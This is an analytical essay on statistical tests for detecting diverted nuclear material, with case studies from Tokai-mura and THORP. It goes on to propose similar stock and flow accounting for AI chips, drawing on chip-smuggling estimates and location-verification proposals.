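To detect the theft, the inspectors must select a defective can and then recognize the defect. Spreading the theft across more cans makes the first step easier and the second harder. To have a 90% chance of selecting at least one defective can, they need a sample of 175 if four of the 400 cans are empty, but only 100 if eight are half empty. If all 400 are slightly short, any can they select will be defective.

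A simple radiation check may expose an empty can, but detecting that a can is 1% short takes weighing and laboratory analysis. If the instrument has a random error of 1%, a 20 g shortfall in one can looks like ordinary fluctuation. The same shortfall across 25 cans would stand out, because their average has a random error of only 0.2%. But if the inspectors' instrument also had a systematic error of 1%, they could measure every can and still be unsure. The IAEA therefore divides its samples among several methods, with many quick checks and fewer precise ones.

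### True and false records

A violator also has to decide what to record. In what the IAEA calls diversion into MUF, the violator removes material and truthfully records what remains. The loss appears in MUF, and the violator counts on sigma-MUF being large enough to explain it. The 3.3-sigma test is meant to detect this method.

A diverter can instead leave the records false. If somebody takes 1 kg from a can but the inventory list still gives its contents as 2 kg, the operator's figures balance, so MUF is zero and the test of MUF passes. Inspectors can find this kind of diversion only by measuring the can themselves and comparing their result with the declared value. The IAEA projects the differences found in a sample onto the whole inventory and calls the result the D statistic, hence "diversion into D".

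A violator could also combine the two methods and keep each discrepancy small. To counter this, the IAEA can recalculate the balance using its own measurements instead of the operator's, which combines both parts of the loss in one number. That number has its own error, and inspectors use the operator's value for any material they did not measure.

Entries for waste are a particular weakness. An operator who overstates the plutonium in discarded waste lowers the book inventory, which makes the apparent loss smaller. Inspectors can counter this by verifying the waste and watching for unusual trends in the entries, but they can measure waste less accurately than any other material.

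### Tokai-mura: 69 kg in the equipment

The plutonium fuel factory at Tokai-mura in Japan had trouble with hold-up soon after it opened in 1988. According to NPEC, powder stuck to the equipment and the balance drifted further each year. The operator, PNC, worked with the American laboratory at Los Alamos on an instrument that could measure the hold-up in place, inside the sealed gloveboxes where workers handled the plutonium. The instrument's overall uncertainty was about 15%.

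By 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg, between eight and nine SQs. An uncertainty of 15% on that amount is about 10 kg, which is more than one SQ. Even if all the missing plutonium appeared to be in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that somebody had taken an SQ. It asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the powder and analyse it in a laboratory, but PNC refused.

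The dispute ended only after the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group that had also published Miller's paper, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the factory, recovered the hold-up and replaced equipment, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

Most of the plutonium had therefore been in the plant all along, which supports the industry's view that a large MUF usually has an innocent cause. But an inspectorate may wait a long time to find that out. The IAEA's timeliness goal for this material is one month, and the answer came more than two years after publication. Even then, the remaining discrepancy of "below 10 kg" could still conceal an SQ.

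Tokai-mura's reprocessing plant had a larger discrepancy, which Japan explained mostly through calculations. In January 2003 the government said that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than power stations were estimated to have sent it, a shortfall of nearly 3%. A few months later it lowered the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste and 12 kg to the fuel's metal tubes, and said that 29 kg had decayed into americium. The explanation is plausible, but it assigns more than half of the original discrepancy to the kinds of waste that are hardest to verify, and Lyman doubts that anyone could know the amounts so precisely.

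### THORP: 190 kg on the floor

A leak at THORP, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, was an accidental test in 2005 of how quickly accounting detects a slow loss. A pipe leading to one of the two tanks where the plant measured incoming material had broken. Over many months, about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel leaked and collected inside the plant. It contained an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, or about 24 SQs.

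NPEC credits the plant's safeguards department with the first warning. In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, its staff noticed a suspicious difference between the amount of material the shippers had declared and the amount measured at the plant. Staff confirmed the leak a month later, and the public learned of it in May. Several safety instruments that should have given an earlier warning were not working.

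The accounts revealed the loss before the safety systems did, which counts in favour of accounting, but the amount was very large. In the illustrative plant with a sigma-MUF of 80 kg, an annual balance would have a 77% chance of raising an alarm at a loss of 190 kg. The theft of one SQ would have been much harder to notice. Eight months was also too long to count as timely for material that a state might turn into weapon components within three weeks.

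The operator, BNFL, said afterwards that its accounting system was designed to provide overall balances, not to follow material from day to day. Yet in 2001, staff from BNFL and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, had jointly described nearly real-time accounting at THORP as fully operational. Euratom had access to the plant's data and apparently ran its own statistical tests, but Lyman found no sign that Euratom had raised the alarm any sooner.

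Three months before the leak became public, an audit at Sellafield had reported a MUF of 29.6 kg of plutonium, and BNFL had insisted that no material had left its plants. The figure alone could neither support nor refute this, because a MUF of that size is unremarkable for a plant with a sigma-MUF of 80 kg, whether or not somebody has taken 8 kg.

### Cameras and seals as a second line

The IAEA responds to these figures by backing the material balance with containment and surveillance. Thick walls and locked tanks limit the ways out of a plant, and cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has used them. An inspector who can establish that no plutonium left the building does not need to distinguish a missing 8 kg from a measurement error. The *Safeguards Glossary* lists eight examples of anomalies that may point to a diversion. A bad result on MUF is one, and others include a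 broken seal, signs of tampering with the IAEA's equipment and a refusal to admit inspectors.

This is a good answer, because a thief at THORP would have had to get the plutonium out of a heavily shielded plant, whereas the leaked plutonium stayed inside. But it means that detection relies mostly on cameras and seals rather than on the accounting mathematics. Suppose cameras and seals had an independent 50% chance of catching the removal of one SQ. Together with the annual balance, which has a 6% chance, they would catch it about 53% of the time, and nearly all of that would come from the cameras and seals. The *Safeguards Glossary* notes that the IAEA can quantify the detection probability of its accounting work. The 50% for cameras and seals, however, is a guess, because the true figure depends on which route the violator chooses and whether the inspectors have thought of it.

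At Tokai-mura, the IAEA still wanted the gloveboxes opened, which suggests that surveillance had not settled the question there. NPEC also cites the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho, who called full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success. Inspectors could not count on that cooperation in a country determined to divert material. The IAEA also shares its on-site laboratory at Rokkasho with the operator, which Lyman regards as an opportunity for tampering.

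Lyman concludes that zero tolerance for diversion is the only acceptable policy, and that if safeguards cannot meet this standard, the case for commercial reprocessing is in question. No measurement with any error could meet it, so his position implies much the same policy as Cochran's, a ban on holding the material. Governments that want to keep such plants have to accept that accounting will find large losses fairly reliably and small ones hardly at all, and that their confidence about the small ones depends mainly on walls, seals and cameras.

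## How inspectors test for losses over time

With only an annual balance, a theft in January may not show up in the accounts until December. Near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) shortens this delay. The operator closes the balance every few days or weeks while the plant keeps running, and inspectors test the growing series of MUF values. Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980) described the design of such systems at Los Alamos. Since then, the main questions about them have been statistical.

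Large reprocessing plants traditionally close a material balance every 10 to 30 days, according to *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015). Near-real-time accounting (NRTA) usually closes one daily or weekly. These quick balances are rougher than a full stocktaking, because few plants have instruments on every vessel and the operator fills the gaps with engineering estimates. At THORP, the British plant with the undetected leak, staff measured the plutonium concentration too rarely for even a weekly full balance. Its roughly daily balances used concentrations inferred from the solution's density, which alone cannot establish that the dissolved material is plutonium.

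### Why frequent balances favour sudden losses

Suppose a plant closes 60 balances, each with a sigma-MUF of 4 kg, and assume for now that their errors are independent. If a violator spreads a loss *M* evenly over *n* periods, each balance shows only *M*/*n*. The errors in the sum of the balances grow with the square root of *n*, so the inspectors can compare the loss with the error in two ways:

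**one balance: (M/n) ÷ σ**

**all balances added up: M ÷ (σ × √n)**

If 60 kg is lost evenly over 60 balances, each balance is off by 1 kg, a quarter of its standard deviation. The sum of the balances is off by 60 kg, almost twice its standard deviation of 31 kg.

Testing every balance separately also causes more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest operator would face three on average over the 60 periods. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% for the whole series, the inspectors have to raise the alarm threshold for a single balance from 6.6 kg to 12.5 kg. The table compares testing at this higher threshold with a single test of the sum, also at 5%.

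| Loss | Alarm from 60 separate tests | Alarm from one test of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg in one period | 97% | 16% |
| 20 kg spread over 60 periods | 7% | 16% |
| 60 kg spread over 60 periods | 11% | 61% |
| 100 kg spread over 60 periods | 18% | 94% |

If inspectors tested each period separately, the sudden loss of 20 kg would normally trigger the alarm at the end of the period in which it happened. But if somebody took one SQ (8 kg) in a single period, that period's balance would have only a 13% chance of triggering the alarm.

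### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The assumption of independence fails for real balances, partly because the closing inventory of one period is also the opening inventory of the next. If the operator overstates that inventory by 3 kg, the first period's MUF is 3 kg too low and the next period's is 3 kg too high, so the errors cancel when inspectors add the two. When they add any number of consecutive balances, the only inventory errors left are those in the first opening inventory and the last closing inventory.

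Systematic errors in the transfers do the reverse: a bias of 2.5 kg per period puts the sum over 60 periods wrong by 150 kg. The variance (the square of sigma) of the sum is therefore

**2σ²inventory + n × σ²random + n² × σ²systematic**

where the last two sigmas refer to the transfers in one period.

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, worked this out for a model plant that separates about 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. It closes a balance every five working days, 40 times a year, and nobody recalibrates the instruments. Their data give the following errors:

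| Source of error | One balance | Sum of 60 balances |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing inventories | 3.0 kg | 3.0 kg |
| Transfers, random | 0.7 kg | 5.2 kg |
| Transfers, systematic | 2.6 kg | 154.3 kg |
| Combined | 4.0 kg | 154.4 kg |

The error in the sum is five times the 31 kg it would be if the balances were independent. By the 3.3-sigma rule, the smallest loss the inspectors could reliably find over these 18 months is about 508 kg, or more than 60 SQs.

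Closing the balance more often doesn't help with this, but recalibrating could help a great deal. Avenhaus and colleagues calculate that if the operator recalibrated everything after each period, the error in the sum would fall to 20.8 kg and the detectable loss to 68 kg. This is a best case because it assumes that each calibration has a new, independent error. An operator who always calibrates against the same slightly wrong reference sample will repeat the same bias.

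### Three tests and a worked example

The single-period test compares each MUF with a fixed threshold, without using earlier balances. The cumulative sum of MUF (CUMUF) is the total of the MUFs from every balance since the start of the accounting period. Inspectors can test it once at the end or after each balance. They can also use it to estimate how much is missing.

Page's test comes from industrial quality control, where E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 to detect when a production process had drifted. It uses a running score that cannot fall below zero:

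**new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + latest MUF − k)**

Inspectors raise an alarm when the score exceeds a limit *h*. A higher *h* means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The reference value *k* is normally halfway between the average MUF of an honest plant and the average MUF under the loss inspectors most want to catch. Subtracting *k* each time keeps an honest plant's score near zero, while a persistent loss larger than *k* pushes it up.

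In this example, inspectors have ten balances with independent errors and a sigma of 4 kg. They are looking for a loss of about 4 kg per period, so they set *k* at 2 kg, and they set *h* at 16 kg. With these values, a plant with no diversion would trigger a false alarm roughly once in 340 balances. The inspectors also test CUMUF once, after the tenth balance, with a threshold of 20.8 kg for a false-alarm probability of 5%. A violator takes nothing in the first five periods and 5 kg in each of the last five.

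| Balance | MUF (kg) | CUMUF (kg) | Page's score (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −6 | −8 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | −11 | 0 |
| 6 | +5 | −6 | 3 |
| 7 | +9 | 3 | 10 |
| 8 | +4 | 7 | 12 |
| 9 | +7 | 14 | 17 (alarm) |
| 10 | +5 | 19 | 20 |

By chance, the plant showed an apparent gain of 11 kg before the theft began. This gain stays in CUMUF and offsets part of the loss, so CUMUF ends at 19 kg, just below the threshold. The statistic in Page's test cannot fall below zero, so the earlier gain does not offset the loss, and the test raises an alarm at the ninth balance, when 20 kg has been stolen. A single-period test would raise no alarm, because no single MUF reaches 10.3 kg, the threshold for a false-alarm probability of 5% over ten balances.

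The example suits Page's test, because the loss starts partway through. Burr and colleagues note that no test is best for every pattern. If the same amount goes missing in every period from the beginning, the plain sum is more likely than any other test to detect the loss. Page's test works best when a loss starts at an unknown time, continues at a steady rate and then stops.

For real balances, inspectors usually first remove the correlation between neighbouring ones. In 1958, K. B. Stewart proposed doing this by starting each period from a weighted average of the measured inventory and the book inventory, with more weight on the more accurate one. In the model plant, if systematic errors did not carry over between periods, the weights after the first balance would be 72% for the measured inventory and 28% for the book inventory, and the error in the starting inventory would fall from 2.1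 kg to 1.8 kg.

A more general version of the method subtracts from each MUF the value predicted from earlier balances. If an instrument is always wrong by the same amount, the earlier balances gradually reveal the bias and the subtraction removes it. The inspectors then divide each result by its own sigma and apply Page's test, usually with *k* set at 0.5. They need to know the size of every error and how the errors are correlated, and Avenhaus and colleagues left open how well the method works when their estimates of these are wrong.

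### The best test against a violator who chooses the schedule

A violator will choose a removal schedule that makes detection less likely. Avenhaus and J. L. Jaech treated this problem as a game in 1981, and Avenhaus and colleagues later restated it. The violator must remove a fixed total *M* over *n* periods and decides how much to take in each. The inspector chooses a test with a fixed false-alarm probability, without knowing the schedule. The violator tries to minimize the probability of detection by the end of the last period, while the inspector tries to maximize it.

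The inspector's best choice is to add up all the balances and test only the total, as if nobody had taken the intermediate inventories. The reasoning is short when the errors are independent. If the inspector knew the amounts m₁ to mₙ, the most powerful test would give each balance a weight proportional to the amount missing from it. Its detection probability would rise with

**√(m₁² + m₂² + … + mₙ²) ÷ σ**

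For a fixed total, this expression is smallest when all the amounts are equal, where it equals *M* ÷ (σ × √n). The most powerful test against equal amounts weights every balance equally, so it tests the plain sum. Only the total affects that test's detection probability, so the violator gains nothing by departing from the even schedule. Any other test would give the inspector a lower detection probability against the even schedule.

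When errors are correlated, the violator's best schedule is slightly uneven, but the plain sum remains the inspector's best test. In the model plant, it guarantees a detection probability of 94.5% for a diversion of 500 kg, but only 9.3% for 50 kg.

This was unwelcome news for NRTA. Burr and colleagues likewise report that closing balances less often gives a higher detection probability for protracted losses.

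#### What changes when speed matters

In the game, an alarm after 18 months is worth as much to the inspector as an alarm the next day, which is hard to accept for plutonium because its conversion time is short. Avenhaus and colleagues describe the resulting conflict, in which the inspector should test as late as possible to get a high detection probability but as early as possible to get a short detection time.

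The usual way to compare tests for speed is by their average run length, the expected number of balances until an alarm. Inspectors want a long run length for an honest plant and a short one after a loss begins. They cannot set the total false-alarm probability in advance, because a test of this kind that never stops will almost certainly produce a false alarm eventually. A test with no end also fits poorly with the IAEA's duty to state at regular intervals whether it found signs of a diversion.

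In 1985 Avenhaus and colleagues knew of no best test in this sense. Yılmaz, Hou and Hero (2016) state in *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* that Page's test minimizes the expected delay in the worst case if the inspector knows how the data behave both before and after the diversion starts. But a violator decides the size of the loss, so the inspector has to guess how the data behave after the diversion starts.

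Testing after each balance, instead of only at the end, lowers the detection probability slightly. For a loss of 19.9 kg over two balances of the model plant, a single test of the sum has a detection probability of 95%. If the inspectors test CUMUF after both balances, at the same overall false-alarm probability, they still have at least 92.6%. With 60 balances and a loss of 500 kg on roughly the violator's best schedule, testing after every balance lowers the detection probability from 94.5% to 90.3%. This seems worthwhile, since it gives the inspectors 59 chances of an earlier alarm.

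These results all assume that the operator reports true measurements. If the inspectors must also allow for falsified data, they can correct MUF by D, the projected difference between the operator's figures and their own, but this simple correction is no longer the best statistic. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* derives a replacement that combines MUF and D with weights based on their variances.

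### Sixty balances of a model plant

Avenhaus and colleagues compared several tests on the model plant over 60 balances, with a total false-alarm probability of 5% and no recalibration. Their loss patterns included losses in 40 consecutive periods, in two blocks of six periods, and in every fifth period. The table gives the detection probabilities of three tests for a selection of these patterns. CUMUF is tested after every balance, and the other two tests use the transformed balances.

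| Loss pattern | CUMUF | Single-period test | Page's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg over 40 periods, starting in the 11th | 6.6% | 24.5% | 95.7% |
| 50 kg in two blocks of six periods, starting in the 20th | 6.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg in eight periods, every fifth from the 11th | 6.4% | 62.0% | 94.5% |
| 50 kg, nearly even over all 60 periods | 8.5% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 500 kg, nearly even over all 60 periods | 90.3% | 21.9% | 26.4% |

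Page's test almost always finds a loss of 50 kg that starts late or comes in bursts, but it usually misses a loss ten times as large that runs through every period. This is because a steady loss can look like systematic error. Spread over all 60 periods, 50 kg is 0.8 kg per balance, which an instrument slightly out of adjustment could also produce. If the loss starts in the 11th period, the first ten balances have already established the plant's normal bias to within about 0.4 kg per balance, and the extra 1.25 kg stands out as more balances come in.

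Detection time also depends on the pattern of loss. When the 50 kg disappeared over 40 periods starting in the 21st, Page's test raised the alarm on average about ten periods after the loss began, by which time the violator would have had about 13 kg. For a plant with 40 balances a year, ten periods is roughly three months, and the IAEA's timeliness goal is one month. When the same loss began in the first period, the average alarm came at about the 50th balance, about nine periods after the violator had finished. For the two blocks of six, the alarm came three or four periods after the first removal.

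These detection rates hold for one plant with known, bell-shaped errors. Yılmaz and colleagues show that detection can depend heavily on modelling normal operation correctly. They simulated an enrichment plant that filled six kinds of order and secretly made 1 kg of highly enriched uranium during about one shipment in five. The inspectors could see only the time between shipments and the average power use. Page's test performed poorly when it assumed a single bell curve for each measure, because honest operation did not follow one. Over 1,000 trials, the only version with a reasonable average delay in detection was the one that modelled the six kinds of order and examined time and power together.

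### One false-alarm budget for fast and slow losses

No single test covers both kinds of loss, so Avenhaus and colleagues recommend two, one based on the cumulative sum and one on the transformed balances. Every additional test adds false alarms. They reject running all the available tests at once, which others had proposed several times, because inspectors could no longer control the false-alarm probability.

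The inspectors can keep control by treating the total false-alarm probability as a budget. If they allow 5% in all and give 2.5% to each of two tests, the total cannot exceed 5%, whether or not the tests are correlated. In the model plant, dividing the budget between a test of each balance and a single test of the sum has this effect:

| Division of the 5% | 20 kg in one period, found by the single-period test | 500 kg over 60 periods, found by the test of the sum |
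|---|---|---|
| All to the single-period test | 97% | no test |
| Half to each | 95% | 90% |
| All to the test of the sum | no test | 94% |

Inspectors therefore lose little ability to detect losses by splitting the false-alarm budget between two tests, and much more by leaving out either test. Dividing the budget further weakens each test more. For the test of the sum to keep a 95% chance of detection, the minimum detectable loss would be about 10% larger with half the budget than with all of it, and 28% larger with a tenth.

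The same problem arises when inspectors divide a plant by location. Burr and colleagues simulated a plant with 13 vessels and tested each vessel's series of measurements as well as the overall balance. The daily error was about 0.70 units for the whole plant but only 0.04 for the input vessel, so a loss from that vessel alone was much easier to see in its own data. An alarm based on the highest individual score worked better for a loss at one point, while one based on the average score worked better for a loss spread over all the vessels. Burr and colleagues set the thresholds by trial and error so that the two parts of their combined test stayed within a false-alarm probability of 5% a year.

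The right division of the budget depends on whether governments fear a quick theft more than a slow one, which statistics cannot determine. No division can make the two equally hard. With the budget split in half, a violator in the model plant who takes 20 kg at once has a 5% chance of escaping the single-period test, while one who takes 500 kg over 18 months has a 10% chance of escaping the test of the sum. Moving the whole budget to the test for slow losses would only reduce the loss that inspectors can detect with 95% probability from about 557 kg to 508 kg. Independent recalibration after every period would reduce it to about 75 kg, even with half the budget.

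## Counting chips and counting chip-time

The tests for sudden and slow losses all start from a material balance, so an inspectorate for compute would first need two balances of its own. One would count chips and the other would count the work they do, because that work is what matters for training a model.

In stock accounting, they establish where each chip is. For a country, the balance is

**missing chips = chips made + imported − exported − destroyed − located**

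with the opening inventory added if the count starts after some chips have already arrived. In flow accounting, they establish what each chip did, hour by hour:

**unaccounted compute = capacity × time − verified workloads − verified idle time**

Unaccounted compute is the compute that known chips could have delivered, minus the amount explained by verified use or verified idle time. The formula is modeled on MUF. No agreement has adopted it, although Baker and colleagues propose a similar comparison between the sources of compute and its uses.

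Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, provides a real example of the first balance. According to press reports, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI, therefore counts about 50,000 chips as missing. Some of these may have been in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, so the gap does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

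For the second balance, the reference cluster has 72 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If inspectors verify 63 million chip-hours of declared work and 6 million of idle time, 3 million remain unaccounted for, or about 4.3×10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization. The result can also be negative, if the declared work exceeds what the listed chips could have done. In that case, either the inspectors have underestimated utilization or the operator has unlisted chips.

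### The error in the flow balance

Counting chip-hours is fairly easy. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the units that supply each server with power, backed by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. It is harder to work out how many of those hours the declared work explains. Once inspectors have checked how many FLOP a declared run needed, they can convert the figure:

**chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilization)**

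Suppose an operator declares a run of 9×10^25 FLOP on H100s, which would take 63.1 million chip-hours at 40% utilization or 50.5 million at 50%. If the operator reaches 40% but inspectors assume that a competent operator reaches 50%, 12.6 million hours of honest work will look unexplained. If inspectors assume 40% but the operator reaches 50%, they will attribute 12.6 million more hours to the declared run than it needed. The operator could use those hours for about 2.2×10^25 FLOP of undeclared work.

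Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume high utilization, because this leaves less room for hidden work, and help honest operators reach it. They report that utilization of around 50% is already common in training, but that it ranges from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of work. Any error in the assumed value is systematic, so it does not cancel out over the months.

Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips draw. But the energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the cooling and the wear on the chip. Chips also repeat some operations during training to avoid fetching stored results, so they perform more operations than the model needs. Throughput also varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 model. For the reference cluster, 1% of a year's output is 1.25×10^25 FLOP.

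### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

In the IAEA's terms, chips are items, like fuel assemblies, and chip-time resembles bulk material. Inspectors can therefore check the chip balance by sampling, as with the cans of plutonium, while the chip-time balance needs an alarm threshold based on measurement error.

Unlike bulk material, past chip-hours cannot be measured again. At Tokai-mura, the operator could settle the dispute years later by opening the equipment and weighing the powder. Inspectors checking last month's chip-hours would have only whatever records survived. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model, but the data may include confidential material such as medical files or classified intelligence. One of their suggestions is to delete it after a short period, perhaps days, especially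 if no discrepancy has appeared. An inspectorate that closed its balance once a month would then find some of the evidence gone, so it would have to close the balance sooner or have the operator keep a random sample of the records for longer.

Chip-time also cannot be saved up. Plutonium left in storage this year can still be stolen next year, but nobody can use an idle hour of chip-time after it has passed, so inspectors don't need to guard idle time once they have verified it.

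A missing chip is more like a stolen centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like stolen uranium. It keeps producing compute for as long as it works, while a diverted chip-hour yields only one hour of compute. If somebody borrowed chips after one count and returned them before the next, the counts would still match, so to detect this inspectors would need surprise visits, or seals and cameras between visits.

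The lasting product of a training run is the model's weights, the internal numbers that training has adjusted. They are stored in a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, can go into only one weapon at a time, and a government that recovers the plutonium has removed that weapon. Recovering the chips would prevent further training but would not undo the run, and neither the chip balance nor the chip-time balance could show where copies of the weights went.

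### One per cent of the chips or one per cent of the hours

Suppose the reference cluster loses 1% of its compute in one of two ways. Somebody removes 1,000 of the 100,000 chips and runs them elsewhere at the same utilization, or all the chips stay in place but each spends 1% of its time, about 88 hours a year, on undeclared work. Either way, 8.76 million chip-hours, or 1.25×10^25 FLOP, go to undeclared work in the first year. After that the totals diverge:

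| Loss | After 1 year (FLOP) | After 2 years (FLOP) | After 4 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of chip-time, first year only | 1.25×10^25 | 1.25×10^25 | 1.25×10^25 |
| 1% of chip-time, every year | 1.25×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 5.0×10^25 |
| 1,000 chips, removed once | 1.25×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 5.0×10^25 |
| 1,000 more chips at the start of each year | 1.25×10^25 | 3.75×10^25 | 1.25×10^26 |

A single theft of chips therefore provides as much compute as a diversion of chip-time that continues year after year. If the thefts also continue, the total compute diverted grows by more each year, and by the end of the fourth year it exceeds the earlier example limit of 10^26 FLOP.

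The missing chips should be much easier to detect than the diverted chip-time. If inspectors pick 229 chips at random from the operator's list and ask to see each one, they have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000 that are gone. The monthly test described at the start would raise an alarm for the diverted chip-time in only 16% of months.

This comparison assumes that inspectors can recognize a genuine chip and that the missing chips were on the list. The first assumption has already failed. *Written Testimony*, which Allen gave to a US House committee, cites a 2024 investigation by *The Information* into smugglers who knew that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers already in China, and attached them to other equipment. Inspectors therefore need an identity that is harder to copy than a label, such as a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. The second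 assumption depends on how well anyone knows the total number of chips.

### How many chips there are

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips, so the total must be estimated. In January 2026, Epoch AI put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributed about 5 million to Google, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. The reference cluster would be 0.5% of that total.

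Chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* derives its figures from company accounts, prices and analysts' estimates. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. The figures do not subtract retired chips, and they cover only the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). A 10% error in the world total would be 2 million H100-equivalents, the size of twenty reference clusters. The estimates can show who has the most compute, but an inspectorate could not use them to rule out a hidden cluster.

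The total also tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, which implies that suppliers added more than a million H100-equivalents, or about eleven reference clusters, a month. An inspectorate that started late would have to reconstruct a large opening inventory.

Concentrated ownership makes the task easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors could cover most of the stock by dealing with five companies. The remaining 29% would still be nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips.

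### How many have gone missing

American export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips to China without a licence, but smugglers get round them, which makes the controls something like a test of stock accounting. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases.

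Epoch AI's later study covers 2024 and 2025 and estimates the total in two ways. The first starts from diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Epoch AI adjusts this figure for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of the smuggling was detected. This gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The second method starts from resale, multiplying the estimated number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells and adding an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. This gives about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

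The table compares the combined result with the CNAS estimate and a later one that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, based on the CNAS figure. All figures are medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
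| Total through 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS, and some of the same chips probably appear in both the diversion and the resale evidence. Averaging the two approaches also gave a narrower interval than either had alone, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling has been exposed. Before any discount for false allegations, the alleged 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% had been exposed, but 2.8 million if only 10% had.

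Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed's missing chips account for about 111,000 H100-equivalents, and another 141,000 come from an American indictment that accuses employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. No court had ruled on either case when Epoch AI published its study.

Even so, the median is about 3% of the world's stock and about a third of all the AI compute in China. It equals more than six reference clusters, although dealers sold many of the chips in small lots to different buyers. These chips would complicate the opening inventory for an agreement between the United States and China. American export records would not show them in China, and the Chinese government might not have a full list either, because reselling them is legal there.

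### Registries and location checks in 2026

A chip registry would replace such estimates with a list of every chip, its owner and its location. Baker and colleagues consider it helpful but not strictly necessary, since owners could also declare whole clusters. Few companies make advanced chips, so officials could start at the factories and then record each sale.

To keep the list accurate, inspectors have to find the chips again. They could visit and count them, which Scher and Thiergart think could begin immediately if governments allowed it. They could also check the chips' locations remotely, using servers at known places that send each chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in mainland China. The Greek article *Μπορεί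 η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;* (Liberal.gr) says GPS would be less suitable because its signals are easier to fake and often do not reach the inside of a data centre.

The main American legislative proposal is the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. It would have the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips and make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In July, the Office of Senator Banks, in *Tech* (2026), relayed a report that the bill would be part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, whose passage was uncertain. NBC News reported that Nvidia has developed technology that could meet some of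 the Act's requirements.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that chips could send their signals through other networks to disguise their location, and that honest companies would bear most of the burden. The first objection is weak against a system that measures delay, since a detour can only delay the reply and make the chip seem further away. Scher and Thiergart raise a more serious threat, that someone could extract the chip's secret key and let another device answer from the declared location. They expect today's chips would need better protection against this.

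Hoefer also points out that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or train a model for a customer with ties to China. Location checks are still a tool for stock accounting, but they cannot replace flow accounting.

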